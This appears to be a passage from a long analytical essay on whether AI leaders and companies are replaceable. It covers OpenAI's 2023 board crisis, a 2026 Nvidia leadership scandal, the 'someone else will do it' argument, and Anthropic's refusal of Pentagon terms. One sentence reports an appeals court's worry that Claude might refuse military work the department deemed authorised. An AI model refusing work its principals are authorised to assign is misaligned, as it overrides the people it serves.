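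We could separate the two readings if we knew how the staff would have treated a different chief executive who could guarantee both the share sale and Microsoft's support. The board never found one. It approached Dario Amodei about taking over and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Still, loyalty alone doesn't explain well why more than 90% of the staff signed, since the workforce had been growing fast and many of them are unlikely to have known Altman well. Money and the safety of signing alongside so many colleagues explain the near-unanimity better, while loyalty among senior staff helps explain why the signatories demanded Altman's return and not just a new board.

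OpenAI's employees had more bargaining power than its directors. The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it could not make researchers stay. Microsoft already had the computing power and rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued the work if the staff had carried out their threat to move there. The models would probably have arrived somewhat later, from a different owner.

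The governance of the work would have changed much more, because a nonprofit board with no duty to investors would have lost its researchers to an ordinary public company. In Greenstein's terms, dismissing Altman may have been indispensable in determining who had the right to stop the work, though it may have made little difference to what AI could do by 2025.

### Eleven days at Nvidia

On 8 November 2026, Huang apologised for being unfaithful to his wife, while Nvidia's board was looking into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him, according to the Observer. One affair was with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The board met to discuss removing him after reports of another affair, with a senior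 executive who reported directly to him, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation*.

Huang resigned on 12 November as president, chief executive and director. The board made the finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, appointed Harvey Jones as Nvidia's first chairman, and began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside the company.

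Some investors wanted Huang back, but Jones and Kress rejected the idea on 17 November, when they presented the company's quarterly results. That week, Huang wrote online that he would be "honored" to return if asked, but the board at first replied that it did not intend to reinstate him, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Many current and former employees, investors and others, including Elon Musk, signed a petition for his return.

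An unnamed source told the Associated Press that Vice-President JD Vance then put President Trump's case for Huang's return to the directors over the weekend. Trump publicly called for it on Sunday, and the board voted for it unanimously on Monday 23 November. The board said it was satisfied with Huang's "candor and ability to lead" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump gave CNBC a different explanation: "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." When an interviewer asked whether he had called in to the board's meeting, he replied that "basically, I was represented at the board" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

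Huang's return was less like Altman's than it looks, although the Associated Press compared them because both men came back after an outpouring of support from staff and investors. OpenAI's directors gave way because nearly all their staff had another employer ready to hire them. Nvidia's directors had turned Huang down days before the government pressed them. There is no sign that most of his staff were about to leave, and few employers could have hired that many people anyway.

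Congress has continued to investigate since his return. Huang answered questions from two House committees in private on 1 December, and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, did so the next day. Lawmakers said Teter had contradicted him (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026). Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Its chairman, Tim Scott, told him he did not care "how indispensable you or others think you are" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

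### Is Huang worth a trillion dollars?

Investors seemed to think Huang was indispensable. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 31% on the day he came back. That added about $952 billion to its value, more than twice the previous record for a one-day gain by an American company, according to Sözcü's *Yeniden göreve geldi değeri 952 milyar dolar yükseldi*. Hong's (2026) *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* treats the gain as the value investors place on him.

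An event study is a way to check such claims. It estimates how much of a change in a share price was due to a piece of news by subtracting what the share would probably have done anyway:

**abnormal return = share's return − β × market's return**

β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Estimating it properly takes a long run of earlier prices, so the table simply sets it to 1 and subtracts the change in the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

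| Trading days | Main news | Nvidia's close | Nvidia | S&P 500 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Huang resigns | $166.19 | −4.3% | −0.4% | −4.0 |
| 13–17 November | AI shares weaken; results due on the 17th | $155.46 | −6.5% | −3.3% | −3.1 |
| 18 November | Strong results; board has ruled out his return | $150.96 | −2.9% | −0.2% | −2.7 |
| 19 November | AI shares fall widely | $145.98 | −3.3% | −2.0% | −1.3 |
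| 20 November | Report of an accounting investigation | $125.53 | −14.0% | −3.7% | −10.3 |
| 23 November | Huang reinstated | $165.05 | +31.5% | +4.7% | +26.8 |
| 24–25 November | Worries about governance, inflation and tariffs | $149.30 | −9.5% | −0.7% | −8.8 |
| 27–30 November | Markets recover | $152.55 | +2.2% | +2.3% | −0.1 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. Most of Nvidia's prices are from finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 12* (2026), the same site's reports for 17, 18, 19, 23 and 25 November, and AskTraders' *Nasdaq Gains on Monday but Wall Street Ends November Lower*. The index values are mainly from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/11/2026* (2026) and its reports for 12, 18, 19 and 23 November.

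The two events don't roughly mirror each other, as they should if both measured the value of having Huang instead of his likely successor. Nvidia fell by more than 14% early on 12 November, to $148.80, but recovered most of that by the close and finished only 4.0 percentage points behind the market. It had finished 4.8 points behind on 5 November, when nobody had resigned. Nvidia fell 9.2% that day and the index fell 4.4%, as investors feared that Democratic victories in the midterm elections would lead to bans on new data centres.

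Perhaps investors had already guessed that he would go. A price moves only by the part of the news that is a surprise. If they put the chance of his departure at *p* the day before, then:

**fall on the day = (1 − *p*) × full loss from his departure**

A rise of 26.8% reverses a fall of about 21%. For Huang's departure to cause a full loss of 21% but a fall of only 4% when he resigned, investors would have had to be about 81% sure on 11 November that he was leaving. Some of them clearly expected it. In the four trading days before he resigned, the main index of chip companies rose 17.2%, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*, yet Nvidia fell on two of those days. Its shares lost about 15% between the end of October and 11 November, while the S&P 500 rose slightly. But 81% is a high degree of certainty, and part of the 15% loss came on 5 November for other reasons.

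The more likely explanation is other good news on 23 November. Nvidia's shares had fallen 14% on the previous trading day after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounts, according to *나스닥 5.3% 폭락*, a report in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. The price was therefore unusually low when Huang returned. American share futures were already pointing to a recovery before Nvidia's announcement.

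Huang's return also sent a political signal. Orton reports that Trump cited his attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law. At the time, the Justice Department was investigating possible export violations at Megaspeed. Shareholders could reasonably conclude that the government would protect Nvidia from serious harm. That expected protection would have been very valuable under any chief executive, and we cannot use the share price to separate its value from that of Huang's own judgement.

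The effects look less dramatic over longer periods. From the close on 11 November, the day before Huang resigned, to the close on 23 November, Nvidia and the S&P 500 both lost 5.0%, so his departure and return had left Nvidia level with the market. By 30 November, a week after his return, Nvidia had lost almost a third of the record gain and was 8.6 points behind the market since 11 November, further behind than on the day he resigned. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 end lower following Nov 23's Nvidia-fuelled rally* reports that investors had begun to weigh the political and governance risks of his return. Republic World's *Nvidia Drags Market Lower As AI Angst Deepens On Wall Street* reports that the president's own holding of Nvidia shares added to those worries.

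These estimates are rough. If Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the market, its abnormal gain on 23 November shrinks from 26.8% to 22.0%. Nvidia is also a large part of the S&P 500, so its own jump raised the market return that the calculation subtracts. Even with both corrections, a few days of noisy share prices can't give a reliable estimate of Huang's value to the company. Investors plainly valued Nvidia more with Huang than without him, but the difference could be anywhere from a few per cent of its value to perhaps a fifth.

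Even a perfect estimate would measure only what shareholders expected to earn. On the day Huang resigned, shares in Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%. Investors apparently expected some customers to buy their chips elsewhere. If a data centre uses AMD's chips instead of Nvidia's, Nvidia's shareholders earn less, but the AI models that run there may be much the same.

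### Why a leader can be hard to remove but easy to replace

A company may be unable to remove a chief executive whose decisions are ordinary. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained how in a 1989 paper on *managerial entrenchment*. Managers can steer a company towards investments that are worth more under them than under anyone else. This makes them expensive to dismiss, and they can use that protection to obtain higher pay, more perks and more freedom to set strategy.

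In an invented example, a chief executive can choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 10 to the owners whoever runs the company. Plan B is worth 8 under her and 2 under anyone else, perhaps because it relies on customers who deal only with her. The owners would do better with A, but she prefers B because dismissing her would then cost them 6. If she left, the company's value would drop from 8 to 2. Newspapers would say she had been worth three-quarters of the company, even though a manager who had chosen A at the start would have made it worth 10.

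A drop in the share price can show that owners now depend on a leader, but not whether they would have been better or worse off with someone else from the start. It also doesn't show whether the leader's decisions matter beyond the company, since exactly the same chips might be made without that leader.

Huang's way of running Nvidia looks at first like entrenchment. He said in 2024 that about 60 people reported directly to him, several times as many as most chief executives have. With so many, there may be no obvious deputy, and only the chief executive sees how everything fits together. The board had no permanent successor ready to announce on 12 November and turned to the company's finance chief while it searched.

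The same facts have an innocent explanation. Sixty people who deal directly with the chief executive may learn more about the whole company than they would under two or three powerful deputies, which would make it easier for one of them to take over. The search also doesn't prove that Nvidia had no succession plan. Boards often keep such plans private, and a plan for an orderly retirement may not suit a scandal that forces someone out within days. The quality of Nvidia's decisions over a year or two without him would be better evidence. The modest fall on 12 November doesn't suggest that investors expected chaos, although many may have thought he would soon be back.

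Shleifer and Vishny's theory may fit Altman better. He held no direct stake in OpenAI and had no votes to protect him from the other directors. But he had negotiated the partnership with Microsoft and the sale of employees' shares, and both depended on other people's confidence in him. These deals were good for OpenAI, and he may not have made them to protect himself, but they meant that dismissing him would badly hurt the company. The same people might have trusted another chief executive as much if that person had spent four years making the deals.

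Leaders can also make themselves harder to replace by withholding information. Directors rely on the chief executive to tell them how the company is doing, so they have a weaker case for a replacement when they are told less. Altman's board complained that he withheld information. Huang told senators that he had not volunteered information about his affairs to Nvidia's directors, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

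Evidence that either man's decisions were distinctive has to come from the decisions themselves. For Huang, the best evidence is Nvidia's heavy spending from 2006 on CUDA, software that lets programmers use graphics chips for other kinds of calculation, years before it brought in much money. A more conventional chief executive might well have cut it, which would have delayed convenient hardware for neural networks. But Nvidia's whole business now depends on CUDA, so any successor in 2026 would have kept it. The decision to fund CUDA may have made Huang hard to replace in 2006, but it wouldn't explain why he might have been hard to remove in 2026.

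### What would the stand-ins have done?

Murati, OpenAI's first interim chief executive, had helped bring ChatGPT to the public and tried to reinstate Altman as soon as she took over, so there is little reason to expect that she would have changed the company's direction. There is more reason to expect it of Shear, who replaced her. In September 2023, two months before he was offered the job, he had said that if AI was then developing at a speed of ten, the industry should aim for a one or a two. His statement meets one of the requirements for judging replaceability because it records what the likely successor wanted before the outcome was known.

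Shear might therefore have slowed OpenAI down, but he began by reassuring people. He promised an independent investigation into Altman's dismissal and said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. He may have meant it, or he may have been trying to stop the staff from leaving. Either way, Shear was fairly likely to decide differently from Altman, but his decision was very unlikely to hold because the employees who trained the models could have gone to Microsoft.

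Jones said Nvidia's operations, customer commitments and product plans would continue without interruption, and Kress said she would build on what Huang had created. The promise of continuity was probably true, because chip designs take years and Kress had been part of the leadership since 2013, though a board would make it whatever it intended. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, took a similar view of the whole industry. Shortly before the resignation, he said that data centre construction was going ahead and that companies could face scandals and changes of leadership, according to Financial Express' *Jensen Huang Resignation LIVE*.

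A successor might have changed how Nvidia used its money. Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips, and it has an estimated $400 billion of financial obligations to other firms. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, called it the industry's "circular-funder-in-chief" and assumed that this activity would "moderate" after Huang's exit. If he was right, some cloud companies would have bought fewer chips and built fewer data centres, which would have affected AI more directly than the share price did. Kress was unlikely to reverse a policy she had overseen as finance chief. An outsider might have, but the board gave itself only 11 days to find one.

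Neither interval was long enough to show much. Suppose a new chief executive would make, on average, one major decision each quarter that the old one would not have made. The chance of seeing at least one such decision is about 5% in five days and 11% in eleven days. So even if both successors would eventually have changed their companies' direction, there would most likely have been no visible change in that time. Nvidia's good results on 17 November don't help answer the question either, since they covered the months before Huang left.

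Some things changed at Nvidia anyway. Huang (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that the company had set up a board committee on national security and export controls and created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence. Jones is still chairman. Several congressional committees were asking how restricted chips reached China, so Kress or an outsider would surely have had to do much the same.

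Huang's testimony, if true, also suggests that important decisions did not always depend on him. He told senators that in June 2025 Teter, the general counsel, had put Megaspeed on a list of companies that Nvidia would not sell to, and that he himself had found out only later, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. But he had strong reasons to present himself as uninvolved, and senators were openly sceptical.

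In October 2025, after Altman's return, OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave investors ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company, though the nonprofit can still appoint and dismiss the company's directors. The board that dismissed Altman might have resisted this. But investors had made part of their money conditional on such a change, and any chief executive who wanted to keep training larger models would have needed that money. The failed dismissal may have had a longer-lasting effect, because any director who thinks of removing Altman now has to assume that the staff could threaten to leave again and that another company would offer to hire them.

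## If one company refuses, does another take its place?

Microsoft was ready to hire OpenAI's researchers within three days of Altman's dismissal. When competitors are this eager, anyone asked to do something harmful can reply, "If I don't, someone else will." Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the same thing.
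2. The results will then be no better than if I had done it.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the results worse.
4. So it isn't wrong for me to do it.

Lines 1 and 2 are factual claims that evidence can test. Line 3 is a moral claim, and many philosophers reject it.

### A scientist, some bandits and a chemist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) thought most people would be reluctant to take this argument seriously, but he also thought it was very hard to challenge, especially for anyone who judges decisions by their consequences. He grouped it with other arguments that a single person's act is insignificant, such as the argument that the act makes too small a difference to notice.

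Glover answers the argument that an act does no harm if its effect is too small to notice with an example listed in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021). A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has clearly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover's principle of divisibility assigns each bandit a fraction of the harm, rather than none.

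The principle doesn't refute the argument that someone else will do it, though. If a stand-in would have taken exactly the same beans, staying at home saves no food. The principle does matter when a substitute would do only part of what the refuser would have done, because the part left undone still counts.

Glover also considered side effects. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), he wrote that acts of moral independence help create a climate with less social pressure and less reverence for the powerful. A refusal that fails to stop something may therefore make the next refusal easier.

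The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known case against line 3 in 1973. George, a chemist with young children and poor health, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

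If only consequences count, George should obviously take the job. Williams doubted that this was right. He thought each of us has a special responsibility for our own actions, different from our responsibility for what others do, and that a theory that ignores this difference leaves no room for George's integrity. People who accept Williams's view can refuse without claiming that refusing will change the outcome.

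For those who do judge by results, the argument works only if the substitute is as able and as quick as the refuser, and no more careful. Refusing reduces the harm if the substitute is less able or more careful, and delays it if the substitute is slower. George's colleague says the rival would be less careful, which would make refusing worse than accepting, but the colleague is the only source for this and wants George to accept.

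### Partial replacement

Economists have a standard way to estimate how much of a withdrawn supply others replace. When one supplier withdraws a unit, the price rises slightly. Other suppliers then sell more, and some customers buy less. The price stops rising when these two changes together equal the missing unit. The outcome depends on two elasticities, which measure how much the quantity supplied or demanded changes, in per cent, when the price changes by 1%. Ignoring minus signs:

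**fall in total output per unit withdrawn = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)**

If the demand elasticity is 0.5 and the supply elasticity is 2, total output falls by 0.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.2 units, for each unit the company withholds. Other suppliers replace the remaining 0.8 units. The table compares this with two other invented markets.

| Market | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Fall in total output | Share replaced |
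|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors can expand fairly easily | 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Competitors have little spare capacity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Competitors expand very easily and the customer is determined | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 | 98% |

The same market can move from the second row to the first over time. Competitors may have no spare chips this month but plenty next year, so a refusal usually achieves more at first than later.

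The formula is only a rough guide to AI. It assumes many suppliers selling the same thing, whereas only a handful of companies sell frontier models, and each sets its own terms. It also measures quantity, not harm. As with a pause that sends customers to riskier competitors, a refusal reduces total harm only if:

**share replaced × substitute's harm per unit < refuser's harm per unit**

If competitors replace 80% of the work a company refuses, refusing reduces total harm unless the substitute causes over 25% more harm per unit. If they replace 98%, refusing increases total harm even when the substitute is only 3% more harmful per unit. The more of the work competitors replace, the more the result depends on whether the substitute works on more harmful terms than the refuser.

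### Google leaves Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. Google supplied software that recognised objects in the footage. After Google's role became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019.

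That gave the Pentagon nine months to find substitutes. By March 2019, the military start-up Anduril had a contract on the project. In December 2019, *Business Insider* reported that Palantir, which makes data software for armies and intelligence agencies, had taken over Google's role. Microsoft and Amazon also received work on Maven. Google's departure may have slowed parts of the project but didn't stop it.

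Maven then grew into the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, now run by Palantir, according to a BBC report that appeared in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Analysts feed satellite and drone images into language models, partly to identify possible targets. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Palantir sells the system, so Sankar may be overstating the improvement.

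Google's departure probably didn't cause this expansion. The Pentagon wanted faster targeting anyway, and language models of this kind didn't exist in 2018. If Google had stayed, it might have built a similar system, or left later when the work turned from labelling video to choosing targets. Google's refusal changed who did the work, but there is little evidence that it changed what the Pentagon eventually got.

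The protest changed Google's own conduct for longer. Within a week of Greene's announcement, the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and it kept that rule until February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. Employees protested again, but Google told them it "proudly" works with the military, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune noted that, unlike in 2018, Google could point to other companies that had accepted similar terms. If the first protest created the climate Glover hoped for, that climate had largely faded eight years later.

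### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

By early 2026 the Pentagon depended on Claude more than it had ever depended on Google. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The military used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning, cyber operations and other work.

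Anthropic's contracts had never covered mass surveillance of people in the United States or fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human. Amodei objected to mass surveillance even where it was legal, because the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He didn't rule out autonomous weapons forever, but he thought current models were too unreliable for them.

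The Pentagon would only deal with companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to Amodei, it threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He pointed out that it made little sense to call Claude both a security risk and essential to security.

Amodei refused, but he also offered to help the Pentagon move smoothly to another provider. Although he hoped the department would reconsider, his refusal was mainly about what Anthropic itself would do, which is close to Williams's position.

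On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Anthropic received a formal letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said that the letter restricted customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, and that Anthropic would go to court.

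The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about how much the company refused. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's terms had ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those terms would rule out far more than the two exceptions Amodei described. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the full contracts aren't public.

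### Two designations and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that winning one case was not enough, because either designation could keep Anthropic's products out of military contracts.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the legal question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found it reasonable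 to fear that Claude might refuse military work the department considered authorised, because Anthropic builds restrictions into the model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

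On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation was still in force in late November.

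### What the substitutes agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's order on 27 February, Altman announced an agreement with the Pentagon that, on paper, put OpenAI in Anthropic's place. OpenAI claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's.

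Google followed two months later with a contract for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The terms are classified, so the public knows them only through leaks.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's agreement, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military use with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
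| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, even if legal | No deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Not intended for mass surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | Not to direct them where law or policy requires human control | Not intended for them without appropriate human oversight |
| Safeguards | Anthropic builds limits into the model | OpenAI keeps control, runs the models in the cloud and has staff involved | Google adjusts its filters at the government's request |

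OpenAI's contract wording on weapons is weaker than its red line. The red line rules out directing autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon policy cited in the contract requires testing, senior approval and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

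OpenAI also relies on a technical barrier. It provides its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access makes some uses harder, but it wouldn't stop a model from choosing targets for a weapon that stays connected.

The surveillance terms improved after the deal. On 2 March, OpenAI added a clause covering purchased personal data, which Amodei had used as an example four days earlier. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Anthropic's public refusal probably helped by drawing attention to the gap. That would be a side effect of the kind Glover described, although OpenAI might have asked for the clause anyway.

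Critics doubt that even the stronger wording binds anyone. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the limits work. OpenAI replies that its staff and software can check how the military uses the models, but outsiders can't check this. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about the limits in its contracts.

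Google conceded more than OpenAI. PYMNTS reports that Google's contract states the system "should not be used for" either purpose without proper oversight, but also that Google cannot veto lawful government decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes the deal as more permissive than OpenAI's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #166*, judged Google's conduct far worse than OpenAI's, partly because Google had faced no deadline or pressure. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the terms OpenAI had accepted, but those terms evidently did not become a minimum.

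After Anthropic's refusal, the limits are weaker than those in its old contracts, but not necessarily weaker than they would have been if Amodei had given in. In that case, the Pentagon could have used Claude for any lawful purpose, and its other suppliers would have had even less reason to insist on limits. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either of the refused purposes, so the difference in limits may have had no practical effect so far.

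### Seven months to replace Claude

The Pentagon signed a substitute within hours but took about seven months to switch to it. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the BBC's sources said analysts were still using Claude in late September, including through Maven and in operations against Iran. On 5 October, more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

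Lauren Kahn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the delay showed that these systems are "not just plug and play". Palantir had built Claude into Maven, and removing it meant changing software that people were using during a war. The military kept using Claude for most of the transition, so the refusal never left it without a model during those seven months.

Officials who supported the switch say the substitutes are at least as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, far faster. In October, Sankar said that Claude had "already been replaced" without affecting operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to praise the result. One official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home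 as in four hours on government systems, but blamed the government's restrictions on connecting AI to other software, not the substitute models.

The dispute also made the next refusal less effective. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering its classified networks with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. If one of them withdraws, the others can take over faster than OpenAI could in February, so the supply elasticity in the formula has risen.

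Anthropic survived its refusal and went public at a value of almost $2 trillion, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price. This weakens any claim that competition left Amodei no choice. But a smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same designation, and Google's managers could cite the legal and business risks when their own staff objected.

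### One willing company is enough

A customer that needs only one supplier gets what it wants unless every capable company refuses. In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem they called the *unilateralist's curse*. Several well-meaning people can each take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each goes ahead if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic person then decides the outcome, and that person is also likely to have made the largest error.

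If each of *n* actors independently has a chance *p* of going ahead:

**chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If ten actors each independently have a 10% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If one of them refuses, the chance is still 61%. Refusing therefore lowers the chance by about four percentage points, while going ahead raises it from 61% to 100%. This is why one actor usually has much more influence by acting than by refraining. For the chance that anyone acts to fall to 10%, each actor's chance would have to be about 1%.

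The curse raises the chance of a mistake as well as the chance that someone acts. Suppose a release would be harmful, and each company's estimate of its value has an independent random error with a standard deviation equal to the size of the harm. One company would wrongly judge the release beneficial 16% of the time. With ten companies, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 82%. If they shared their estimates and went ahead only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 0.2%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommended deferring to the group in roughly this way.

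The calculation assumes that each actor decides independently. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of anyone going ahead would be 10%, not 65%. Real companies watch each other, which can raise or lower the chance that one goes ahead. A public refusal may persuade others to refuse, or it may leave a valuable contract open for them. When OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, it knew that Anthropic had turned down the Pentagon's terms.

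The unilateralist's curse applies better to the release of model weights than to the Pentagon's contracts. Once one company releases a model's weights, no one can recall them, and even a well-meaning company could misjudge the danger. OpenAI, Google and xAI may have disagreed with Anthropic about military AI because they had different values or wanted the business. In that case, pooling the companies' estimates would not have resolved the disagreement.

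### Technologies that others could have built but didn't

People appear to have held back some useful technologies for long periods, which suggests that one willing actor isn't always enough to move a technology forward. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts lists examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), including human cloning, genetic changes that children inherit, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and certain vaccines.

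The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, effectively blocked human trials of a vaccine against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s because of safety fears. A company elsewhere could have gone ahead, but only by giving up the richest market for medicines. The regulator didn't have to persuade every manufacturer to refuse, because it controlled access to a market they all needed. The case also shows that restraint can be a harmful mistake, since these bacteria kill about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

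In 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funding. Researchers waited until scientists agreed on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. The main US funder of medical research then developed those rules into conditions for its grants. The halt lasted only months, and the scientists ended it themselves once they thought they could work safely.

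One scientist did go ahead with inherited genetic changes despite a broad consensus against them, as the curse would predict. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and there was no rush to follow him. His experiment with two children did not make the technique common, whereas a single release of model weights can give everyone the model.

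Geoengineering is a similar case. Make Sunsets, a small American company, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico in 2022, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. A few balloons have no measurable effect on the climate. Someone who wanted to cool the planet would have to fly aircraft for years, and other governments would notice and could try to stop them.

The history of biological weapons shows the risk of relying on promises. The United States gave up its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme, which outsiders could not inspect.

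Grace's list probably overstates how often restraint works. She chose cases where restraint seemed to have happened, and some of the technologies may not have been very tempting. She herself suggested that some weapons might not be useful. Few parents want a cloned child, so the absence of clones is weak evidence of what companies would do with a profitable technology.

Where restraint held, substitutes usually stayed out because a regulator or funder controlled something they all needed, few people had the skills, and others could see and punish anyone who went ahead. Military AI also has few capable suppliers, but the work is secret and the government is the customer. Instead of punishing a supplier for going ahead, the government has punished one for refusing. A law against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons would bind every supplier, but Axios reported in April that Congress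 was far from passing one.

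## Does AI policy depend on who holds office?

Congress has passed no broad law on AI, so presidents make most American AI policy through orders and licences that a successor can quickly cancel. This gives them a lot of discretion, even though leaders of democracies seem to affect economic growth less than autocrats do. But a new president often comes from another party, and the technology will have changed since the last election, so a shift in policy may be due to the president, the party or changes in the technology.

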